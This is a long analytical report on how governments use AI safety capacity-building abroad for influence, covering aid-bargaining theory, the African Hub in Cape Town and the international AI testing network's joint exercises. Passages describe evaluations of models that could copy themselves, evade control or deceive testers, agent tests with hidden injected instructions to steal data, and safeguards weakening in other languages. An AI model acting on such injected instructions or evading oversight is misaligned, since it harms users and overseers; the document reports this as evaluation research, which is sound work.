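# AI Safety Capacity-Building Abroad as an Instrument of National Influence

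## What AI safety capacity-building is and how it can carry influence

AI safety capacity-building means helping another country test AI systems, manage their risks or govern their use. Britain, Canada, China, the United States, the United Nations and some private foundations all offer such help. It may consist of research grants, courses for officials, advice on drafting laws or shared software for testing AI models. Donor governments usually present it as a way to reduce risk and spread the benefits of AI. It can also win them political support, customers for their companies or a say in other countries' rules, so it is also a matter of foreign policy.

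One such offer is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in South Africa, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched on 28 September 2025. Britain and Canada fund it through AI for Development (AI4D), their joint aid programme for AI research and policy in Africa and Asia. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*, published three days after the launch, lists four tasks for the hub: teaching African researchers, policymakers and communities to detect and deal with harms from AI, developing governance frameworks and technical tools for African conditions, involving communities in the design, and giving African participants a place in global rule-making.

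The university gets the means to pursue questions it thinks others have neglected. Jonathan Shock, interim director of its AI initiative, complained at the launch that safety research had concentrated on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) reports that he wanted urgent work on election disinformation, AI-driven surveillance and effects on jobs in African societies.

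Britain's return is harder to identify. At the time, its ministers spoke only of what Africa would gain. Seven months later, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2026), argued that Britain needed "leverage" and should become "an indispensable partner" to other countries, partly by working with them on standards for how AI is deployed. Kendall mentioned neither the hub nor aid, and named mostly rich partners. The speech is therefore good evidence of what Britain wants from AI partnerships in general, but only weak evidence of why it paid for a laboratory in Cape Town. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, observe that poorer countries are commercial opportunities for the leading AI companies and geopolitical ones for those companies' home governments.

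### The main terms

AI capacity-building covers far more than safety. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers policy exchanges, technology transfer, technical assistance, staff training and joint research laboratories, but nothing military. Much of this concerns whether a country has AI at all. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) puts computing power, data, models and skills first, and adds national strategies and international cooperation as "enablers". In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Safety capacity-building is the part that deals with testing, risk and governance. It overlaps with the rest, because a country without computing power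 or trained staff cannot do much testing of its own.

Technical assistance is aid in the form of expertise, training or advice rather than money or equipment. Aid statisticians prefer the term "technical co-operation", which the OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines as grants for the education or training of people from recipient countries, together with the pay of consultants, advisers, teachers and administrators who work there. Under the same glossary, spending counts as official development assistance, the standard measure of aid, only if its "main objective" is the recipient's economic development and welfare. This excludes primarily commercial deals, but a development project can still qualify if the donor also hopes to gain something from it.

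An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Britain's AI Security Institute asks, for instance, how much a model could assist a cyber attack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. (Aid agencies use the same word for judging whether a project worked, which is a different exercise.)

Government bodies that run such tests on advanced models and study their risks are generally called AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes their work as research, standards and international coordination. Most have no power to regulate, but the European Union's AI Office can demand information from companies and punish breaches of the law. Some institutes' names have changed with politics. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the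 AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it also stopped monitoring risks to society at large, according to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025). The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Three kinds of help

In joint testing, governments test the same models or share their testing methods. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes an early case in which Britain and the United States committed to developing sets of tests together, running joint exercises on publicly accessible models, exchanging staff and sharing information about risks. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most members are rich and bring some expertise, so it is not always clear who is giving help and who is receiving it.

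They are far from equal in capability, though. Kendall said in April 2026 that the British institute had tested and verified a claim by the American company Anthropic that its Mythos model could discover new cyber vulnerabilities. Few governments could have tested such a claim. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that the better-equipped institutes lend experts to the rest and share tools with them. It adds that they may hold back because findings about a model can be commercially sensitive or touch on national security.

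Assistance with policy and regulation comes closer to the recipient government's decisions. AI4D began in 2023 to help at least ten countries create regulatory frameworks for AI. *AI for Development* (2025), the annual review by the FCDO, Britain's foreign and aid ministry, reports that by April 2025 researchers with AI4D grants had contributed to drafts of the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa. Many of these advisers work at universities in the region. A foreign government paid them but did not send them. Whether their advice reflects British or Canadian preferences remains an open question, since payment alone does not show that it does.

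The last kind is training bundled with technology, where people learn to use or govern AI on systems supplied by the giver or its companies. The American AI Exports Program, through which Washington promotes packages of American AI technology abroad, creates an opportunity for such training. According to an official cited by China Daily (2026), China's training for developing countries addresses gaps in technology, talent and governance together. Tied aid is an older, related practice that requires the recipient to buy goods and services from the donor's country or a small group of countries. Bundled training needs no such rule, because staff who know one company's system have a reason to keep buying it.

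A single programme can mix these kinds of help. The Cape Town hub is to produce both policy frameworks and software for detecting risks.

### Five routes to influence

Influence is a change in what a recipient does, or can choose, that favours the giver, apart from the reduction of risk itself. The last condition excludes a good deal. If testers in Nairobi find a dangerous flaw in a model that people in London also use, Britain benefits, but what it has gained is safety. Influence in the stricter sense can travel by five routes:

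- Votes in international bodies: more than 140 countries co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, which China had proposed, as Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reported.
- Adoption of the giver's standards: Kendall promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of the international network in July 2026, and governments that learn to test in this way may write it into their own rules.
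- Markets for the giver's firms: the United States helped to fund the wider collaboration around AI4D, and executives of Google and Microsoft welcomed it in the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023).
- Personal ties with officials: a British agreement with Australia provides for staff exchanges between the two countries' institutes, according to Entrepreneur UK's *UK–Australia Pact on Fast-Moving AI Security Risks*.
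- Control over something the recipient needs: five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by Kendall's figure, and a government with authority over such companies may be able to grant or refuse access.

These examples show where influence could occur, but none proves that it did. The resolution's 140 co-sponsors are not proof of Chinese influence, because it promised help to developing countries, most of which had good reason to support it whatever they thought of China, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously. Detecting votes given in exchange for help would require an issue on which supporting China went against the recipients' own interests.

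Some donors are open about their aims. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says American work in the international network should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that Britain build on its institute, which gives the country "international standing that capital cannot buy".

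Despite such statements, the help can be useful to the countries that receive it. In the early 2000s Britain's aid ministry worked with Vodafone, a British telecommunications company, on ways for poor people in Kenya to send money by mobile phone. The result was M-Pesa, which became Africa's most successful mobile money service. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) cites a study that credits M-Pesa with helping one in every 50 Kenyan households to escape extreme poverty over the eight years to 2016. Vodafone, for its part, gained a place in a new market.

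The same holds for AI safety. A government that hopes for gratitude or a good reputation has a reason to make its help work. But it may also have a reason to favour projects that look good at a summit, or to help friendly countries rather than those where the risk is greatest. A strategic motive is therefore a reason to examine a programme's design and results, but it is not evidence about either. A programme can also reduce risk and still carry influence. For example, a country may get better at testing models and, in the process, become less free to choose whose models it buys.

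### Legitimacy, dependence and effectiveness

Three tests help to judge an offer, and an offer can pass one and fail another.

An arrangement is legitimate if those affected by it have good reason to accept it. The General Assembly asked for cooperation "with full consideration of the needs, policies and priorities of developing countries". Evidence of legitimacy would include who chose the subjects of the work, whether the recipient could refuse or change the terms, and whether the giver disclosed its own interests. The Cape Town hub looks fairly good on the choice of subjects, since Shock's list is plainly different from the British institute's. But a speech at a launch is weak evidence, because grantees rarely criticise their funders in public. A government's consent is not conclusive either, since citizens who fear state surveillance may object to help that their ministers welcome.

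Dependence is how much a recipient would lose, and for how long, if one giver withdrew. It can be estimated from the share of a laboratory's budget that comes from a single source, who owns the data and tools, how many staff could stay on, and how quickly another funder could step in. Actual withdrawals are better evidence than estimates. The American aid agency USAID was among the partners at AI4D's launch in 2023, and by April 2025 FCDO was describing its involvement in the funders' group as "previous". British funding is limited too. ICTworks, a website on technology in aid, compares the £70 million that FCDO has allocated to its technology directorate for the three years from 2026/27 with the ministry's £53 million commitment to AI4D for 2024 to March 2029. The periods overlap only in part, but the comparison suggests that an AI4D laboratory could not expect much other British technology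 aid if the programme ended.

Capacity-building is effective if it reduces risk. The number of people trained is weak evidence of this, since a course may change nothing. Better evidence would show that a country's staff can find faults in a model that they would have missed before the help, preferably by comparison with similar countries that received none. The strongest evidence would be proof that a regulator acted on such a finding and prevented harm. AI4D has no evidence of either kind yet. FCDO gave the programme's first-year outputs a score of A+, but had set no milestones for outcomes in that year. It will judge the effect on policy by the number of countries in Africa and Asia that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. A score can rise for reasons unconnected with AI4D, and a country with better policies on paper may still be unable to enforce them. In Cape Town,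 the UCT AI Initiative advertised a master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping in 2026, but the fellowship's value will depend on what its graduates go on to do.

### Chronology, 2023–2026

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches AI4D.
- May 2024: governments at the Seoul summit announce an international network of AI safety institutes.
- 1 July 2024: the UN General Assembly adopts its resolution on AI capacity-building.
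- November 2024: the network begins work, by the AI Security Institute's dating.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 26 July 2025: China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as reported in Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).
- 28 September 2025: the African Hub opens in Cape Town.
- December 2025: the network drops "Safety Institutes" from its name and Britain becomes its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
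- 6–7 July 2026: Geneva hosts the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on the dates given by the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation.
- 16 July 2026: 29 countries sign the agreement that founds WAICO, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### Where the evidence comes from

These efforts are recent, and there is little direct evidence of their results. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* noted in 2024 that the institutes were too new to assess their outcomes with confidence. AI4D's first review covers a year that FCDO described as mainly spent building the programme. WAICO is less than five months old. Researchers can use official records to establish what governments promised, signed and spent, and theory to work out what a giver and a recipient would each want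 from a bargain, but they can't establish from either what the help changed.

Foreign aid offers a much longer record. Reality of Aid (2016), a critical report on donors' practice, estimated that technical co-operation alone made up between a quarter and a half of all official aid, and found that donors largely ignored recipients' ownership of the work. Statisticians can compare decades of aid budgets and UN votes to test whether aid affects how recipients vote. Studies of reform track what happens to institutions after donors impose conditions or send experts. Nuclear, military and cybersecurity assistance is closer in subject to AI safety, because the donor also shares knowledge about a dangerous technology and worries about where it will end up. The best sources on recipients' perspective are case studies of governments choosing between offers or losing a donor, and surveys of the people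 concerned.

The comparison with aid is imperfect. Most aid goes from rich countries to poor ones, while much joint testing takes place among rich countries. Donor governments also control their own aid budgets, but private companies hold most of the advanced models and computing power. A government that offers help with AI may therefore be promising access to models or computing power it does not own.

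## Theory: the bargain between giver and recipient

### Where AI risks arise

Whether help abroad can reduce a risk depends on where the risk arises. Some risks arise where companies build AI models, others where people use them, and others in whichever country is least able to prevent misuse.

Development risks include a model learning to deceive its testers and thieves stealing a powerful model from its developer. Few countries host companies that build the most advanced models, so most of the people who can reduce these risks work for those companies or for the governments with authority over them. Training a regulator in Ghana does little to make a laboratory in California safer, though it could help indirectly. Extra testers may find faults that others missed, provided the developer gives them access and acts on what they find. A large group of governments could also jointly refuse a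 model that failed their tests. Both possibilities favour joint testing among countries that already have skilled staff over new institutes in countries that have none.

Risks from use depend on local conditions. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English may give dangerous advice in Hausa. Most of Jonathan Shock's worries in Cape Town, such as election disinformation, are of this sort. Local people have to do much of the testing, because outsiders rarely know the languages or how the hospitals, courts and elections work. Help should therefore go where AI use is growing faster than officials' ability to supervise it. Most of the benefit stays in the recipient country, so a giver that pays for such work either cares about the people there or expects some other return.

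Misuse is different again, because the harm can cross borders. A gang that wants to use an AI model to attack British banks can work from any country with a decent internet connection, and it has a reason to choose one where the police won't notice. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because everyone's safety depends on the least protected place. To prevent misuse, help should go to the least prepared countries, whether or not they are friendly with the giver. But attackers also need skills, money and equipment. A country that offers none of these is a bad base however weak its police, so the countries that should get help are not simply the poorest.

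A giver that cared only about safety would follow these priorities. If the money went instead to countries with useful votes or markets, that would be evidence against safety as the main motive. The two patterns of giving can overlap, since a big country where AI is spreading fast is also a big market. Small countries with serious gaps and little to offer in return are more revealing cases, as are close allies that need hardly any help.

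### Help in exchange for policy

One influential theory treats aid as a trade. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) assumes that leaders want to stay in office. Every leader depends on a "winning coalition", the supporters without whom the leader would fall. Its members come from a larger "selectorate", the people with some say in who rules. In a democracy the coalition is a large part of the population, while in a dictatorship it may be a few generals and businessmen.

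Leaders with large coalitions cannot pay off their supporters one by one, so they rely on public goods, including foreign policies that many voters like. Leaders with small coalitions can hand out money, jobs and contracts. This difference makes a deal possible. The donor's leader spends some tax revenue on aid and gets a policy concession that voters at home value. The recipient's leader gives up a policy that citizens may have wanted, and uses the aid to compensate the few supporters needed to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, conclude that both leaders gain from such deals and that the recipient's citizens lose.

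Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on aid from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1960 and 2001. Relatively poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to get aid. Among countries that got any, the amount rose with wealth, the size of the coalition and the importance of the country's policies to donors. The theory can explain both results. A dictator will grant concessions for little aid, so donors often make the deal, whereas a leader who must satisfy many people requires more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith infer that donors had little humanitarian motive. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the pattern of aid alone, since a donor who wanted to relieve poverty would also favour poor countries. It is harder to see, though, why such a donor would give more to the richer recipients.

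The theory fits AI safety help less well than it fits cash. A government can't reward its supporters with a course on testing language models, though it can more easily use study trips, well-paid posts and data-centre contracts as favours. *Aid is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2016) likewise distinguishes between kinds of aid and between donors with different aims. The claim that citizens lose is therefore weaker for training than for money or equipment, and weaker still if the training makes citizens safer.

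Invented numbers can illustrate the limits of such a bargain. Suppose that help with AI testing is worth 10 to a recipient government. If nobody else offers anything, the government will accept conditions that impose a burden of up to 10. Now suppose a rival offers help worth 6 with no conditions, and the government can take only one of the two offers. It will accept the original offer only if that leaves it with at least 6, so the conditions can impose a burden of at most 4. If the giver uses 3 of the 4 on diplomatic favours, such as support for its candidate in a UN election, only 1 is left for safety conditions.

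In general, if the help is worth *b* and the best alternative is worth *r*, the recipient accepts conditions costing *c* only when *b* − *c* ≥ *r*. Favours and safety conditions both count towards *c*, so a giver that pursues influence may have to settle for less safety. Three of the assumptions matter:

- A recipient that can accept both offers loses little by taking the rival's help as well, and the rival then limits the giver only so far as the two offers duplicate each other.
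- Some safety conditions cost the recipient nothing, because its government wanted the reform anyway.
- The costs are those of the government, and a limit on police surveillance may cost ministers a great deal while benefiting the public.

The figure of 4 is also a ceiling, and how far below it a deal falls depends on how well each side bargains. Wang (2021), in *Bargaining power and U.S. military aid in the post-cold war era*, tried to measure this. Earlier researchers had often treated American aid as a decision that Washington made alone, first choosing which countries qualified and then how much each got. Wang instead modelled the amount as μ(*x*) + *w* − *u* + *v*, where μ(*x*) is a baseline set by the recipient's characteristics, *w* is the recipient's success in pushing the amount up, *u* is American success in pushing it down, and *v* is random noise. On average, aid came out 4 per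 cent below the baseline, which suggests a slight American advantage, but results varied widely between deals. Wang inferred bargaining from what the baseline leaves unexplained rather than observing it, so an omitted cause that pushes aid in one direction can look like bargaining.

Not every recipient has rival offers. *Racing for Influence*, a working paper on American and Chinese aid, finds that each country tends to give less where the other gives more, but that the two may compete directly in democracies, especially after a change of government. If help with AI follows the same pattern, many recipients will have only one serious offer, and democracies will have the most room to refuse conditions.

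The exchange theory would be doubtful if recipients with good alternatives accepted the same conditions as those with none, or if givers helped countries regardless of what those countries could concede. Tests of whether aid buys votes at the UN bear directly on this. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), an article on counterterrorism that shares its main title with the 2007 paper, starts from the puzzle that larger amounts of conditional military aid go with less security cooperation from recipients. If aid simply bought cooperation, the opposite should be true. The correlation does not refute the theory, because donors may pay most where cooperation is hardest to get, but it shows that the size of a programme reveals little about what the giver received.

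### Why threats to withdraw are weak

So far the example assumes that recipients keep their side of the bargain. They have a reason to do so only if they expect to lose the help otherwise, and a giver that wants the help to continue may be unable to make a convincing threat to withdraw it. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. Someone known to help people in need gives them less reason to avoid needing help.

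Bourguignon and Gunning (2016), in *Foreign Aid and Governance*, a survey of research on aid and institutions, trace the problem to timing. Suppose a donor promises more aid if the income of the poor rises, but an economic shock then makes that income collapse. Under the agreement the donor should now pay very little, but the poor need help more than before, so a donor who cares about them pays anyway. A government that foresees this can ignore the condition from the start. Svensson describes the same circle in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, in which donors give aid according to need and recipients who know this have little incentive to reduce that need.

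Bourguignon and Gunning's solution is to make aid conditional on actions that the donor can observe before it pays and that the government cannot undo. Few AI policies meet both requirements. A government can pass an AI law to obtain a grant and then underfund the regulator. Publishing test results is a better candidate, since nobody can make them secret again.

A second illustrative example shows why a sincere interest in safety makes the problem worse. A programme costs the giver 3 a year and spares it 5 in risk, perhaps because the recipient's police now catch criminals who would have attacked the giver's banks, so the giver gains 2. If it withdraws because the recipient has broken a condition, it loses that gain. The recipient can work this out, and so has reason to doubt the threat to withdraw. The threat would be easier to believe from a giver whose own risk the programme did not reduce,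 because that giver would save 3 by withdrawing.

Whether the giver can credibly threaten to withdraw depends on which condition the recipient breaks. If the recipient refuses to vote with the giver at the UN, the programme still spares the giver a loss of 5, so the threat is still not credible. If the recipient stops its police from using the training, the benefit may fall to 1, and then the giver gains by withdrawing. A giver whose only interest is safety can therefore enforce conditions that the programme needs to work, but has trouble using it to extract unrelated favours. This gives recipients some protection, particularly in work on cross-border misuse, where the giver has the most to lose by leaving.

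Selfish donors face a similar difficulty. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (2004) models a recipient that awards a contract only to a company willing to lobby its home government to continue the aid. If the donor then punishes the recipient for breaking a condition, the donor's own company may lose business. A country that buys an American or Chinese AI system along with the training it receives might gain an advocate in the supplier.

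The habits of aid agencies add to the problem. According to *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done* (Svensson, 2003), most donors allocate money to a country and decide separately when to pay it out. Once they have committed the money, spending it becomes a goal in itself. Data from about 200 structural adjustment programmes, which offered loans in return for economic reforms, supported the view that payment did not depend on a country's effort. Berlinschi (2014) notes that the World Bank almost never cancels a programme, even when the recipient has obviously not complied. In *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?*, Barder (2005), a former British Treasury official, recalls a large donor that tied future aid to conditions it knew the recipient had already met. This let the donor tell people at home that its aid rewarded performance, without risk to either side.

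Repeated dealings can make threats more credible. Suppose the giver's benefit falls from 5 to 4 when the recipient breaks a condition. The giver still loses 1 in the year it withdraws. But if a one-year suspension persuades the recipient to comply from then on, the giver gains 1 in every later year. Let δ be the value the giver places on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. The suspension is worthwhile if δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1, that is, if δ exceeds one half. Most governments should be that patient if they expect the relationship to last.

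However, many programmes, such as AI4D, have an end date, and in the last year the giver has no later compliance to gain. A suspension can also do permanent damage if a laboratory's best staff leave during it. Nor does patience guarantee a good result. *Samaritans, Rotten Kids and Policy Conditionality* cites the folk theorem from game theory, which shows that patient players who keep meeting can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. These include compliance, but can also include a settled habit of broken promises and continued payments.

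Reputation matters most when a giver deals with several countries, because cutting off one of them warns the rest. Svensson builds on this by proposing that the giver promise a total sum to a group of countries and divide it according to their relative performance. In the example, if spending the same 3 in another country would spare the giver 6, the giver would be better off moving the money, and the threat would become believable. However, countries could collude to keep their efforts low, and agency managers might resist losing control over their budgets. With AI, competition suits risks from use, where a well-run project in Kenya may do as much good as one in Ghana, but not cross-border misuse, because better policing in Kenya does not close a gap that criminals can exploit elsewhere.

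If a giver has a reputation for withdrawing, a country may decline to build a testing institute around its help, or may demand easier terms. Barder regards unpredictable funding as the biggest constraint on the effectiveness of aid, since governments can't plan long reforms around money that may stop.

Donors can also monitor more closely instead of threatening to leave. Bourguignon and Gunning describe a model in which a leader chooses what share *y* of the aid to divert, so as to maximise *y* − θ*y*² − γπ(*by*). Here θ is the strength of domestic discipline, for example from voters, *b* is how closely the donor monitors, π is the chance of detection, which rises with both *b* and *y*, and γ is the penalty. When domestic discipline improves, the donor relaxes its own controls, sometimes by so much that diversion increases. With AI assistance, diversion might mean using tools built to detect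 disinformation to find critics instead. Monitoring would make this easier to discover, but the donor would still have to be willing to impose the penalty.

If the Samaritan's dilemma is important in practice, givers will usually keep paying after recipients break conditions, and those with the most safety at stake will be the most reluctant to stop. It would be evidence against the dilemma's importance if givers regularly withdrew when conditions were broken. A withdrawal that follows an election or a budget cut in the giver's own country would not count, because the recipient's conduct did not cause it. Conditional aid offers a much better test than AI assistance, because its record covers decades of reform programmes rather than a few years.

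### Influence without a stated condition

A giver may be able to gain influence without threatening anyone. A shared standard lets governments compare results and avoid repeating each other's tests. But once officials have learned one country's methods and software, switching to another's is expensive.

Such switching costs change the first example, in which the rival's offer was worth 6 and limited the giver's conditions to 4. Suppose that the recipient has since trained its staff on the giver's system and would have to spend 4 to change over. The rival's offer is now worth only 2, so the recipient would accept conditions costing up to 8. The limit has doubled because of help that came with no conditions. A recipient that foresees this can ask for more at the start or insist on tools that work with any supplier's models, but a government with few technical staff is less likely to foresee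 it.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines a stronger form of dependence, in which many countries rely on the same hub. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to become centralised because newcomers connect to the best-connected members, services become more useful as more people join, and those at the centre learn more than the rest. Anyone who wants to leave must persuade many others to leave too. Companies build these networks for profit or efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them.

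SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, is their main example. In the 1970s European banks and some American ones feared becoming dependent on a system owned by the bank now called Citibank, so they built a cooperative alternative. It carried its first message in 1977, when it served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had itself become a hub that hardly any major bank could do without.

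A government that controls a hub can exert two kinds of pressure. Farrell and Newman call the first the "panopticon effect", in which the government collects information that passes through the hub, and the second the "chokepoint effect", in which it cuts others off. The government needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority. The United States and its allies had both in finance and could exclude countries from SWIFT when they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information through American companies, but it lacked the institutions to make them shut other countries out.

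By this standard, most AI safety training is not a hub. Nobody can take back what an official learned on a course, and software that a government has downloaded or a model that it runs on its own computers is also fairly safe. But when testing depends on a company's servers, the company could record what the testers ask or end their access, and the government with authority over it might be able to order either. The American and Chinese governments have authority over such companies. Britain coordinates the international testing network and may shape its standards, but that role gives it no authority over American companies. The country that provides the help may therefore not be the one that gains the leverage.

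A long-standing view counts against this theory. As Farrell and Newman acknowledge, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to have several hubs and to become less unequal as others filled the gaps. Keohane and Nye also stressed that dependence is usually mutual. AI offers some support for this view, since recipients can choose between American and Chinese models and can run some of them without the developer's permission. Farrell and Newman use two historical cases to check that their own argument is plausible, both involving networks that matter greatly to security. The cases show that hubs can give governments power, but not how often they do, and neither case concerns AI.

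Using this power also tends to weaken it, because countries stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them than staying. When the United States moved to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT encouraged Moscow to look for alternatives. Farrell and Newman think America's allies could damage its position more than its rivals could, because the allies control or could build other hubs.

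If switching costs matter, recipients should keep a giver's tools and standards even after a somewhat better or cheaper alternative appears, and should later accept terms they would have refused at the start. Frequent, easy switching would contradict this. The claim about hubs holds only if a government can observe or interrupt something recipients need and recipients have no ready substitute. If a giver cut off access and its partners found a replacement within weeks, they were not as dependent as the theory requires.

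## Official records: the international network for testing AI models

Governments organise much of their joint AI testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so if a government gains influence by writing a common standard or controlling access to models, signs of it should appear there. The Network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not rich. The members' joint reports, guidance and press releases are good evidence of who did which part of the work, but weaker evidence of motives, because governments publish what they agreed on and seldom disclose their earlier disagreements.

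### From safety institutes to measurement science

The Network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI as the Network's founder, although governments had announced the plan in Seoul six months before that meeting. In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name. The UK government attributed the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics may also have influenced it, as it had when Britain and the United States renamed their own institutes.

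The network now focuses on how to measure what models can do. In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. These former safety institutes left open the large question of whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm.

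The first detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations, in which a computer scores the model's answers, often with the help of a second AI model. It is meant for third-party evaluators (those who neither built nor sell the models they test), whether or not their country belongs to the Network.

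Under the guidance, evaluators first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. They then choose from existing benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, and check that the questions measure the right thing. Next they adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs as well as it can, a step called "capability elicitation". They should do this on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the rest for the final test. Otherwise they may tune the model to the same questions they use to score it. Finally, they run the test, keep full records and look for faults, such as the model finding the answers online.

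This would help a new team run a test that someone else has written. The guidance does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, of how a model is inclined to behave, and of agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves. Agents are next on the agenda, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

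### A joint exercise, step by step

By October 2026 the members had published the results of three joint tests. The table draws on the two full reports and on *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which works out from the published documents what each member did in each test.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models tested for language differences | Languages | Kenya's recorded part |
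|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | None; the report names only the leaders |
| February 2025 (languages and cybersecurity) | Singapore and Japan; Britain for cybersecurity | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Scored and analysed answers in Kiswahili |
| July 2025 (agents) | Singapore; Britain for cybersecurity | Two unnamed models | 9 | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated, scored and analysed Kiswahili; helped to analyse the cybersecurity results |

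The exercise on agents is the most instructive because Kenya contributed more to it than to the others. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Seah and colleagues justify the choice of fraud and leaks by pointing to AI-written phishing emails and the personal data that AI assistants handle, but they do not say who chose these topics.

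Most of the test material came from public benchmarks. France contributed one of these, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. The full set had 156 tasks of three types. In some, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily carry out in an unsafe way, for instance by posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the tests could not harm anyone.

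The institutes translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. This was harder than translating a conversation because the tools were computer code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. Singapore then used Moonshot, its own testing platform, to run the main tests on two models. One was a large closed model, which only its developer controlled, and the other was a smaller model with "open weights", which others could download and run. Two other AI models judged the results. People from the participating institutes then scored the same results for their own languages, following Singapore's instructions.

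The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. Not all the failures involved dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The results come from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore treat the scores as less important than what the institutes learned about method.

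The institutes' findings about the AI judges matter more for countries new to testing. One judge disagreed with the human scorers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government that trusted an automated test score in one of these languages could be badly misled. The institutes needed people who read Kiswahili to find this out.

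The earlier exercise on languages tested chatbots. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In Kiswahili and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions. An English-speaking tester would probably have missed this, which is a good argument for using joint testing to reduce risks from use. But the members ran both exercises to improve methods, and the reports do not establish whether any developer later fixed a model as a result.

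### Where influence could enter

Whoever leads an exercise has the most say in what it measures. Adan and colleagues distinguish "design authority" (control over what is tested and how) from "infrastructure authority" (control over the computing power, data, money and model access a test requires). In all three exercises, the leaders held both. They ran the tests and built the tools for analysing them, while the other members mostly supplied languages, tasks and comments.

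The most powerful countries did not always lead, however. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three exercises. The United States helped lead the pilot, is recorded only as commenting on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise, and did not take part in the third. Singapore wrote the scoring instructions for both later exercises, so this small state may have had more influence over the details than the United States, which claims to have founded the Network.

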